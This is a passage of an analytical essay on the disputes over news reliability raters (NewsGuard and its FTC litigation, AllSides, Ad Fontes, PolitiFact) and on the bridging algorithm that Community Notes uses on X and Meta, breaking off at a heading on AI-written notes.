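The FTC pursued the same concern when Omnicom, the third-largest buyer of advertising space, sought to acquire Interpublic, the fourth-largest. *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that the merger would concentrate the market and could harm competition. With fewer large buyers, a boycott would need fewer participants. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the merger if the new company made no agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. An FTC official said that individual advertisers would remain free to choose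 where their ads appeared.

Newsmax objected that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard, which says it doesn't rate political viewpoints. In its final order in September 2025, the FTC widened its definition of political or ideological viewpoints to include opinions about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows journalistic or ethical standards.

The FTC had reason to broaden the wording, because agencies that wanted to boycott conservative sites could say they were avoiding "misinformation", and the earlier order might not have stopped them. But the new definition treats a judgment that a story is false as a political viewpoint. It would apply equally to an unbiased rater, so NewsGuard could not escape it by making its ratings fairer. MediaPost's *Watchdogs Blast Omnicom-IPG Merger Conditions* reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had already objected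 to the earlier version, arguing that choosing where to advertise is itself protected expression.

### NewsGuard's First Amendment case

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson in February 2026. It mainly argues that the First Amendment protects private speakers from the government and that rating news is a form of journalism. A private company that gives a website a bad score is expressing an opinion, even if the score costs the website money, and a government agency that punishes the company for that opinion is breaking the law, even if the opinion is biased. The outcome of the case would therefore not show whether NewsGuard's ratings were fair.

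NewsGuard's first claim is that the demand was retaliation. It has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. It cites Ferguson's attacks on it before he became chairman, and an April 2025 interview in which he said regulators can investigate companies and "cost you a lot of money". NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages, and its legal expenses were approaching 30% of its brand-safety revenue. It put its share of the brand-safety market at under 0.1%, which it considered too small to justify an antitrust investigation. It also argues that the demand was far too broad, and that the FTC could use its customer list to pressure those customers.

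Ferguson replies that every investigation costs its targets money, and that NewsGuard would face no penalty for refusing to comply unless a court ordered it to do so. He adds that NewsGuard had not changed what it published, and that FTC staff had narrowed the demand in January 2026. He argues that NewsGuard's ratings could not have caused the demand, because recipients that did not rate news had received demands too. He describes his earlier remarks as ordinary statements of an enforcement official's priorities.

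The number of recipients is fair evidence that the FTC did not single NewsGuard out. But Ferguson was ruling on a complaint about his own motives, and courts had been sceptical of the FTC in a similar case. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, had received a demand on the same day as NewsGuard. A district judge blocked it as likely retaliation. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend her order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission, et al* (2025). One of the three judges, Justin Walker, dissented and considered Ferguson's comments far from incriminating.

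NewsGuard's other claim concerns the Omnicom order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator's pressure on insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not punish a group's speech by coercing its business partners. NewsGuard says the FTC did this when it made Omnicom give up NewsGuard's ratings as a condition of approving its merger. A long-standing client later declined to renew its contract with NewsGuard, citing "recent developments".

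Ferguson responds that the order does not name NewsGuard, applies to every rater of this kind, and closed a gap that public comments identified. NewsGuard says that only Newsmax and groups it funds had asked for such a change, although Ferguson also cites a comment from the British broadcaster GB News. The order seems to give NewsGuard a stronger case than the investigation does. The investigation might have ended without any action against NewsGuard, but the order directly limits what a major customer can buy, and Newsmax had lobbied for the change and named NewsGuard as its target.

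### The settlements and the appeal

In April 2026 three more large advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled with the FTC over alleged boycotts. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the settlements bar the groups from considering a publisher's political or ideological viewpoints when buying ad space, unless a client tells them to. The settlements also restrict them from directing ads based on a third party's journalistic standards. The FTC called these terms "materially identical" to Omnicom's.

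Days later the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlements had resolved the matter. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped its demands to Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index, another organisation that rates news sites.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the FTC said the settlements proved it had not been retaliating against NewsGuard for its views. Crovitz replied that NewsGuard had no contracts with the three agencies, which in his view undercut the FTC's claim to be worried about competition. Neither argument is conclusive. Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and the FTC could have had a sound case against the agencies and still have wanted to punish NewsGuard. As for Crovitz's argument, the agencies could have coordinated a boycott using somebody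 else's list.

The withdrawal ended the demand for documents but left the restrictions on the agencies in place. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have protected the company while the case continued. According to a NewsGuard lawyer cited in U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm. She left it free to ask again, but it appealed immediately.

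The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Because the appeal concerns a temporary injunction, the judges could decide it on harm alone and leave the constitutional dispute for later.

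## AllSides and Ad Fontes, which rate news with politically mixed panels

NewsGuard's analysts are journalists, a profession that many conservatives distrust. Two other American companies, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, have people from the left, centre and right rate the news together. AllSides rates only an outlet's political slant. Ad Fontes also scores the outlet's reliability, and conservatives have attacked the company much as they attacked NewsGuard.

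### How AllSides rates slant

For a full editorial review, AllSides brings together six to nine panellists, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, who classify their own politics using the company's quiz. Each panellist first studies the outlet alone and forms an opinion, and then the panel discusses what its members noticed. Each member then scores the outlet from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). AllSides averages the scores within each political group and then averages the three results. The panel can change the final score only if everyone agrees on another one. Smaller reviews use one person from each group.

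AllSides labels a source Center if its score is within one point of zero. Scores from 1 to just under 3 on either side are Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores further out are Left or Right.

AllSides has no formal scoring rubric because it thinks fixed weights introduce bias. Its example is a story with a neutral photo and a heavily slanted headline. A rubric might average the two and call the story moderately biased, when most readers would say the headline matters far more. This is a reasonable point, but without a rubric, an outlet has no written rule to cite when disputing its rating.

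AllSides also surveys members of the public, who rate articles with the logos, photos and reporters' names removed so that they can't mark a story down just because it comes from CNN. In its *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), a survey of 438 people, every political group placed MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) on the left. But Republicans on average rated The Hill Lean Left and The Daily Wire, a conservative site, Lean Right, while Democrats and independents rated them Center and Right. Hiding the source removes one cause of the hostile media effect, but people still judge content partly by its distance from their own views.

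Hidden-source surveys can also give strange results. AllSides (2025) describes a survey in which 543 people rated the opinion section of *The Wall Street Journal*, which AllSides had classed as Lean Right. Respondents overall rated it Lean Left, and the Republicans rated it Left. They had seen only 12 headlines and articles, so a few columns critical of a Republican president might explain the result. AllSides then called for another editorial review.

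AllSides generally averages its panel and survey results, and gives older reviews less weight: 55% after 15 months and 10% after two years. It can also adjust the result by hand. AllSides describes its ratings as the average judgment of all Americans, but when the public and the panel conflict, the company decides what to do.

Visitors to the AllSides website can vote on whether they agree with a rating. Many objections may prompt a new review, but votes don't change the rating directly, because voters can see the outlet's name and may come mostly from one political side. AllSides acknowledges that more than half of voters often disagree with a rating. Some think an outlet rated Lean Left should be rated Left and others think it should be rated Center, so their average can match a label that most of them rejected.

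### How Ad Fontes adds reliability

Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first Ad Fontes chart in 2016 as a hobby. The company now has 40 active analysts, who have helped to rate more than 94,000 articles and episodes. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, explain that at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score each item on two scales:

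- Bias runs from −42 (left) to +42 (right). Analysts consider the positions an article promotes, its language, and what it leaves out.
- Reliability runs from 0 to 64. Analysts consider whether the claims are true, whether the headline fits the story, and whether the article is fact, analysis or opinion. Fact reporting scores 48 or more, opinion usually 24 to 32, and misleading or false content below 16.

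The three analysts usually meet by video call. They read the article, score it separately and then see one another's scores. If the scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If the scores are still too far apart, the article goes to a second panel.

Ad Fontes calculates an outlet's overall score as a weighted average of its articles' scores. It gives more weight to articles with reliability below 24 or a bias of more than 6 points in either direction, because it thinks even a small amount of fabricated news makes a source unreliable. The exact weights are a trade secret, so an outlet can look up its articles' scores but can't recalculate its overall rating.

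Ad Fontes' analysts know which outlet they are rating, unlike AllSides' survey readers. Otero defended this practice in a journalism institute's comparison of the two charts, arguing that "no one encounters content blind" (Poynter, 2021).

### One disagreement under both methods

Suppose both companies rate the imaginary conservative trade site from the NewsGuard example. The three AllSides panellists score the whole site, while the three Ad Fontes analysts score one of its articles, which states as fact that foreign exporters pay the entire cost of American tariffs.

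| Rater | AllSides: slant | Ad Fontes: bias | Ad Fontes: reliability, first score | Ad Fontes: reliability, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +4.5 | +16 | 14 | 14 |
| Centre | +3.0 | +12 | 18 | 18 |
| Right | +0.9 | +11 | 28 | 20 |
| Average | +2.8 | +13 | None yet | 17.3 |

AllSides would label the site Lean Right, even though two of the three panellists scored it as Right and the third as Center. AllSides says it describes such disagreements on an outlet's page, but a reader who sees only the chart will miss them.

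The Ad Fontes analysts' bias scores are close enough for the company to average immediately. Their reliability scores are 14 points apart because the right-leaning analyst sees the article as opinion and the left-leaning one sees it as false. After they look at the New York Fed's figures, the right-leaning analyst lowers the reliability score to 20. The average is now 17.3, which is below 24, so this article will pull down the site's overall score more than an ordinary article would.

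Unlike the AllSides panel, the Ad Fontes panel could not finish its work without deciding who paid for the tariffs. A conservative reader might also wonder whether the evidence persuaded the right-leaning analyst or she gave in after two colleagues kept pressing her.

### Whether leaving out truth reduces hostility

AllSides says it does not rate accuracy because it is "not a Ministry of Truth". Ad Fontes Media rates reliability as well as bias. AllSides rates NewsBusters, the Media Research Center's site, as Right, which NewsBusters can hardly dispute, because its own About page says it exists to expose liberal media bias. In *NewsBusters Bias and Reliability*, Ad Fontes rates the site "Hyper-Partisan Right" and "Unreliable, Problematic", with a reliability score of 19.99.

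The MRC used AllSides' ratings of outlets as left or right as the standard in its case against NewsGuard, so it evidently trusted them. But in 2023 it published a long attack on Ad Fontes.

This contrast fits the idea that people accept a description of their politics more easily than a judgment of their honesty, but the companies also differ in other ways. AllSides co-founder John Gable worked on campaigns for Mitch McConnell and George H. W. Bush, according to CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025), while the MRC portrayed the leaders of Ad Fontes as left-wing activists. Ad Fontes also sells its scores to advertisers, so a low score can cost an outlet money. The Federalist, which Ad Fontes rates as unreliable, objected in *Meet ‘Ad Fontes Media,’ The Left’s Latest Tool For Annihilating Conservative Voices* (2023) to the company's influence over advertising and schools as much as to its scores.

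A bias rating is also less useful if it doesn't measure accuracy. A careful conservative magazine and a site that invents stories about Democrats could both be rated Right. AllSides tells people to read across the spectrum, which is good advice only if they have another way to avoid sites that make things up.

### Attacks from the right and the left

The MRC calculated that Ad Fontes rated 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable and 2.9% as unreliable, compared with 32% and 29% of right-leaning outlets. The MRC's founder, Brent Bozell, called the whole system "a lie" in The Daily Wire's *Media Ratings Firm Trying To Influence What News Sites You Visit*.

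Otero replied in Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* that the MRC had counted any outlet not exactly at zero as left or right, although the company treats scores within six points of zero as the middle. Nearly half the sources in its database were both reliable and in this middle band. By the company's own count, the sources outside the band were still lopsided, with 204 reliable and 58 unreliable ones on the left, and 19 reliable and 211 unreliable ones on the right.

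As with NewsGuard, unequal results don't prove that the raters are biased. Otero suggested that most journalists lean left and that right-leaning outlets publish less on subjects such as science and culture, though she called these ideas "initial musings". Neither side compared similar articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

The MRC also cited Otero's remark that her three analysts arrive at a single score "99% of the time", arguing that people with truly different politics would not agree so often. She replied that she had meant scores within the eight-point range. Agreement within that range is less suspicious than perfect agreement, but the figure still counts analysts whose scores moved closer after a discussion. Their scores from before the discussion, broken down by politics, would be much better evidence of whether left and right see an article the same way.

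Otero told The Daily Wire that most of Ad Fontes's advisers and investors lean left, but that its analysts are evenly divided. Jennifer Furlong, the company's conservative communications director, who has also worked as an analyst, defended the company on her podcast, Communication TwentyFourSeven. This did not reassure critics such as The Federalist, which described the analysts as only "supposedly" diverse.

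Ad Fontes has critics on the left too. The hosts of The Young Turks, a left-wing video network, complained that Fox News ranked far above them and suggested that an investor had a grudge against them. Otero replied in Ad Fontes Media's *What the TYT Critique Misses About the Media Bias Chart* that they had misidentified the investor and had probably compared their videos with Fox's website. Fox's television network had a score close to theirs. When a blog for academic and research librarians published an article criticising the chart, Otero began her reply in Ad Fontes Media's *What the ACRL Blog Critique Misses About the Media Bias Chart®* by rating the article as unfair persuasion with a "hyper-partisan left" bias, which is unlikely to persuade a critic who already doubts the ratings.

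A writer at Poynter raised another objection, asking why Joe Rogan's podcast was rated closer to the centre than *The Wall Street Journal*. In a letter that Poynter (2023) published, Otero explained that some of Rogan's episodes leaned strongly left and others strongly right, so they averaged out. The podcast scored much lower than the *Journal* on reliability, but someone who looked only at its bias score could mistake a mix of extremes for moderation.

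### Who uses the ratings, and what partisans think of them

AllSides has rated more than 2,400 sources and says it reaches several million people a month. CJR reports that AllSides' clients include Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico, so it takes money from some of the organisations it rates, as IPSO does. It also offers newsrooms a bias audit and certifies those that pass. Paying AllSides did not spare Newsweek an unwelcome Lean Left rating in the December 2025 survey.

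Ad Fontes has customers in advertising and education. The American advertising agencies' association, 4As, has presented the company's chart to its members. Ad Fontes's analysts cannot keep up with the news, so the company trained a machine-learning model on their scores. The model now rates about 150,000 articles a day for commercial customers. Its scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average, but that average does not measure whether the model errs more often against one side.

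Researchers also use the scores. *Exploring partisans' biased and unreliable media consumption and their misinformed health-related beliefs* applied them to the news sources of 3,276 American adults. People who usually voted Democratic chose sources with an average reliability of 42.9, compared with 38.1 for those who usually voted Republican. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings cannot measure bias objectively. If the panels rated conservative outlets too harshly, the study would have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

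There seems to be no independent poll asking Republicans and Democrats whether they accept either company's ratings. The nearest evidence is two surveys in which people rated AllSides' own news content with the source hidden. In both, every political group rated it Center on average. But in one survey of 735 people, only a third of responses were exactly in the centre, while 28% were to the left and 39% to the right, according to AllSides. Participants were also judging AllSides' articles, and might have felt differently about its rating of their favourite newspaper.

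The evidence for Ad Fontes is even more indirect. Every panel includes a conservative, but the company has still recommended papers that few Republicans trust. Ad Fontes Media's *Study Shows Democrats Trust Online/Print National News Sources More Than Republicans* includes *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* among its 41 recommendations. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2025), 49% of Democrats but only 16% of Republicans trusted the *Times*. For the *Post*, the figures were 37% and 14%.

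### Ordinary people as judges

A company could also ask the public which sources it trusts instead of using trained panels. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in two preregistered experiments, published in 2019, with 1,010 people from the online labour market Mechanical Turk and 970 from the survey company Lucid. Participants said whether they knew each of 60 news sites and how much they trusted it. The list included mainstream outlets, highly partisan websites and sites that publish invented stories.

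Republicans and Democrats both trusted the mainstream outlets far more than the other two groups of outlets. The gap was wider among Democrats, mainly because Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less. But when the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

That correlation is impressive for people with no training, but Nieman Lab points out that it came largely from the low ratings both groups gave to partisan and fake sites, and that they disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. A balanced crowd can therefore identify a site that invents stories, but it may not settle whether CNN is more reliable than Fox News, which is the kind of argument Ad Fontes and NewsGuard keep having with their critics.

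The experiments also showed that the choice of raters matters. In 2018 Facebook planned to count trust ratings only from people who knew a source. When Pennycook and Rand left out people unfamiliar with a site, the crowd became much worse at spotting unreliable sites. Rand explained to MIT News that the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them.

### Objections to the centre, the scale and the panels

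Both companies measure slant from a centre that can move. Ad Fontes defines its bias scale by the positions of current elected officials, including the median leaders of each main party. If Republican leaders turn against free trade, a newspaper that has always supported it may move left on the chart.

Six AllSides reviewers independently scored 15 headlines and seven articles from The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Trump, and moved its rating from Lean Right to Left (AllSides, 2026). They cited articles that compared Trump's immigration policy to Nazism and said he had been dozing in cabinet meetings. The Bulwark's politics may have changed, but opposition to Trump may also have come to be seen as left-wing in itself, whatever a writer thinks about taxes or abortion.

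Ad Fontes replies that its scores describe where content stands in today's politics rather than against a timeless norm. It updates its analysts' training and is phasing out scores more than five years old. That is enough for someone choosing what to read this week, but a publisher whose score has changed still can't tell whether its journalism changed or the parties did.

What counts as left or right also differs between countries. A health policy that is mainstream in Britain might be far left in America. Since March 2025 Ad Fontes has rated more than 140 foreign outlets against their own country's politics. This removes an obvious distortion, but a score of +10 in Germany no longer means the same as +10 in the United States. Its analysts still live in America, and they work from study guides and sometimes translation tools.

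Even within one country, a single left-right scale leaves out many political views, such as those of a libertarian who wants both lower taxes and open borders. AllSides' editor, Henry Brechter, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the company's system was "too confined to the left/right binary". AllSides is developing an AI tool to set out perhaps ten positions on an issue.

The objection to the panels is that their members choose to take part. AllSides has recruited unpaid readers for its surveys through its own newsletter, website and social media. Only 28 of the 543 people in its 2025 survey of *The Wall Street Journal* and other outlets placed themselves in the Right category, so that group's average depended on very few people. Ad Fontes' analysts apply for the job. Half have a graduate degree, and their most common professions are journalist, teacher and librarian. Conservatives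 who want a job discussing news articles with liberals may not have much in common with typical Newsmax viewers.

AllSides adjusts its survey results for the political mix of respondents, and admits that a panel might include a moderate Democrat but no progressive. Ad Fontes asks analysts for their views on 23 subjects, from gun rights to school choice, and has colleagues check whether each analyst is in the right political group. These checks make it harder for a liberal to pose as a conservative, but they don't give conservatives outside the company any say in who represents them. Ad Fontes' critics had no reason to accept a conservative the company had chosen.

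## From professional fact-checkers to Community Notes

Community Notes, a system for correcting misleading posts on the social network X, relies on volunteers rather than a panel chosen by a company. The volunteers write and rate the corrections. An algorithm uses past ratings to identify which volunteers usually disagree with each other, and X shows a correction only if volunteers on both sides find it helpful. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, introduced a similar system in the United States to replace the professional fact-checkers it had paid since 2016.

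### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta began paying outside organisations to check posts after false stories spread widely on Facebook during the 2016 election. Its American partners came to include PolitiFact, the news agency AFP and Check Your Fact, a site owned by the conservative *Daily Caller*. Each partner needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school. The IFCN's code requires fact-checkers to be non-partisan, be open about their sources, funding and methods, and correct mistakes publicly. An outside assessor examines each applicant. Like the criteria for British press regulators, the code mostly covers how an organisation works, so certification does not show that a particular verdict was right.

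When a fact-checker rated a post false, Meta added a label and showed the post to fewer people. Automated systems then applied the label to copies of the same claim. Meta decided on these penalties and barred its fact-checking partners from rating posts by politicians.

Republicans distrusted fact-checkers long before Meta dropped them. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff on the system that became Community Notes, cites a Pew survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Pew's figure for Democrats was 29%. Poynter mentions a Rasmussen survey in which 88% of Trump supporters said they did not trust media fact-checking.

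### Is PolitiFact biased?

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire!". Researchers at the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University used software to analyse about 10,000 of its articles, most from 2010 to 2017. They removed quotations and obvious party words, then tested whether the remaining words could predict the speaker's party. Words such as "helped" and "think" pointed to Democrats, and "Fox" and "according" to Republicans. PolitiFact used both more positive and more negative words about Republicans than about Democrats. The researchers found no systematic difference in how it treated the parties.

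The software predicted the speaker's party with only 58% accuracy. PolitiFact had published 1.4 times as many articles about Republicans as about Democrats, so guessing "Republican" every time would have been just as accurate. The result fits the conclusion that the wording was even-handed, but one of the researchers, Noah Smith, told Poynter that their tools might have been too weak to find a difference. The study was also part of a grant PolitiFact had received to improve trust in fact-checking, and Poynter owns PolitiFact.

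Critics have mostly complained about which claims PolitiFact checks and how it rates them, and a study of wording can't settle those complaints. NewsBusters' *'Nonpartisan'??* (2025) counted PolitiFact's rulings on named politicians and officials from January to May 2025. Republicans received one of the three worst ratings in 58 of 68 checks (85%), and Democrats in 9 of 23 (39%). President Trump received one in all 24 checks of his claims. Other Republicans received one in 34 of 44 checks (77%), so he does not account for the whole gap.

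NewsBusters said it did not mean its count to imply that PolitiFact was wrong to check any of these claims. Without evidence of wrong verdicts or of similar Democratic claims that PolitiFact ignored, the count shows only unequal results, as the NewsGuard averages did. Fact-checkers also look for claims that seem doubtful, so their verdicts don't measure how often a politician lies. A blind comparison by politically mixed raters would be more informative here too.

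### Why Meta ended the programme

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, added that the fact-checkers' biases had affected what they chose to check, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a tool for censorship. In *Community Notes*, a guide to the new system, Meta says it does not want to be an arbiter of truth and prefers to draw on "a broader range of voices".

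The fact-checkers replied, in an open letter and in interviews, that they had never removed a post. Meta had decided what happened to posts they rated false and had required them to follow a code of non-partisanship. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) called the decision "a sop to the Trump administration". Mantzarlis used to run the IFCN, so he is not a neutral observer.

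The fact-checkers had the better argument about censorship, because Meta could have kept the labels and stopped reducing the reach of posts. Their reply to the accusation of bias was weaker, since a certified organisation can still be unfair in choosing what to check. But Meta published no analysis of their verdicts to support that accusation.

### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, before Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X. Volunteers attach a short note to a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, which allowed a large or well-organised group to push through notes that everyone else disliked.

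Twitter's researchers replaced it with bridging, which rewards content that people who usually disagree both rate well. Their model predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = general average + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

The rater term measures how generous or harsh a person's ratings generally are. The positions are numbers on a single axis, which the model estimates from the ratings without data on anyone's party. People who like the same notes end up on the same side of zero. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for these effects, and X uses it as the note's score.

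Suppose a post says that foreign countries paid every cent of the 2025 tariffs. Note A reads, "More lies. Trump's tariffs are a tax on working families." Note B gives the New York Fed's estimate that Americans bore most of the cost, with a link. Earlier ratings placed the raters Ana and Ben at +1 on the axis and Carl and Dee at −1. The general average is 0.5, and all four have a rater term of 0.

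| Rater | Position | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dee | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The axis can explain every rating of note A. If the note's position is +0.5 and its note term is 0, the model predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for Ana and Ben, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for Carl and Dee. Both sides liked note B, which the axis can't explain, so the model fits those ratings with a position of 0 and a note term of 0.5.

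X shows a note only if the note's own term is at least 0.40, its position is between -0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions. Note B passes the test on term and position, and note A fails it. If six more people on Ana's side rated note A helpful, 80% of its raters would have rated it helpful, but its own term would still be 0 because the model already predicted that they would like it.

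In practice four ratings are not enough for note B either. The computer fits all the numbers together, with a penalty on large values that is five times as heavy for the note term as for the positions. This pushes the model to explain ratings by viewpoint first. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

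note term = average unexplained rating × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 8.97)

For note B this gives 0.5 × 4 / 12.97, or 0.15. The note would need 36 ratings like these, from both sides, to reach 0.40. Notes rated higher relative to their raters' usual standards need fewer ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026), a paper by X's engineers, puts the effective minimum at ten ratings.

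X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions, unlike those of Ad Fontes, which keeps its weights secret. But few users could follow the calculation, and some of its effects are strange. Laprevotte points out that an extra favourable rating can lower a note's score if the rater is on the side that already likes the note. The 2022 version also ignored raters whose past ratings had matched the eventual outcome less than 66% of the time. This and similar filters removed about half of all raters. They were meant to exclude careless raters but could also exclude people who sincerely disagreed with the consensus.

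The single axis is another simplification. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second axis barely improved the model's predictions, and according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses only one. One axis may be adequate for American party politics. But the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that in countries also divided by religion, language or caste, majority groups could agree on notes that harm a minority.

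### Whether both sides trust the notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm on people who had never taken part in Birdwatch. In April 2022 they surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with notes. People who saw notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, with no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

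Opinions of the notes differed more by party. Nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But many of the remaining Republicans were neutral, so at least 70% of each party found the notes helpful or were neutral. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by bridging did better than those chosen by simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Bridging therefore seems to have helped most with the group that distrusted fact-checkers, although the researchers were evaluating their own employer's product.

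An independent experiment suggests that people trust the notes for a different reason, which is that they explain what is wrong with a post. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some misleading and some not. They randomly assigned people to see the misleading posts with a bare warning from experts, a bare warning from the community, or an explanatory note. People on the left and the right both trusted the notes more than the warnings. Drolsbach and colleagues attribute this mainly to the explanation rather than to greater trust in the community. A professional's correction with an equally good explanation might have earned as much trust. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies, found that people generally trust professionals more.

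Bridging did not produce equal results for the two parties. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025), Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that contributors had flagged more than twice as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They also found that Republicans did not meaningfully outnumber Democrats on X, so user numbers could not explain the difference. The result is hard to blame on liberal fact-checkers, because Community Notes does not use professional fact-checkers.

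It still doesn't prove that Republicans post misinformation twice as often. Volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, and earlier research found that they tend to flag content they disagree with. If more of the active writers were liberals, Republican posts would attract more proposed notes. Bridging can't fully correct for this, because it can block unfair notes but not add fair ones that nobody wrote. Musk himself complained in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were gaming Community Notes.

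### Why most notes never appear

According to Laprevotte, X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post went up. In earlier studies, about 80% of a post's engagement had happened by the time its note appeared. Notes still reduce further sharing by 45% to 62%.

Some notes seem to be missing because they got too few ratings, rather than because left and right disagreed about them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten ratings, so there was little evidence that people disagreed about them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that had met every condition in X's main model except the 0.40 score. A third would have reached that score if they had kept getting similar ratings. But among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings after their first day.

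X could reduce this backlog without giving up bridging. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its raters provide evidence at least as strong as they did for several notes X has already shown. In a test on past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes. Raters chosen to represent the wider population graded these notes about as highly as those that only X's method would have shown.

More ratings would not help where the sides really disagree. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes claims that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claims relied on screenshots taken while the Associated Press (AP) was updating its figures. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claims, and fact-checkers quickly explained the error. People and AI programs proposed notes,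 but none passed the rating process.

A professional fact-checker can publish a verdict that one party hates, but under Community Notes' bridging rule, either side can block a correction by refusing to rate it helpful. Readers then see the false post without the correction. The rule may also help manipulators. In simulations, a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress accurate notes they targeted.

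Bridging gains broad acceptance partly by avoiding the hardest cases, since X does not show a note that one side as a whole rejects. Users do see corrections they dislike, but they give these some credence because people from their own side have approved them. But we can learn little from this acceptance about how partisans would respond to a body that had to rule on every dispute.

Volunteers also rely on the professionals they are supposed to replace. DiResta's program often can't open official election websites because they block automated visitors, so it has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information.

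### Meta's version

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. A contributor's ratings start to count after they have rated ten notes. Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes, and it allows notes on politicians' posts, which its fact-checkers could not rate. Someone whose post gets a note can request a review by different contributors, and the note comes down if they find it unhelpful. Newsmax had no such right of appeal against NewsGuard.

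By September 2026 Meta had more than 1.4 million Community Notes contributors in the United States and had published over 50,000 notes. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the number of notes with the more than 49 million pieces of content that Meta labelled in the European Union in 2025 under its fact-checking programme. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, and the comparison favours them because the European figure includes automatic labels on copies of the same claim. Meta's rules now also let contributors approve a note for near-identical posts.

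Meta told Mantzarlis that it labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. But the notes seem to address different claims from those that fact-checkers choose. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

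*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the November midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics. Some corrected false claims by politicians, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. Outsiders can't yet check how raters split on the notes because Meta has not released the kind of data that X does.

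Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. It is keeping its fact-checkers there during the test, but plans to move away from them once it is confident that notes work well. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that LatamChequea, a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, has asked Meta not to move away from fact-checkers. Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what result would persuade it to keep them.

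### Notes written by AI

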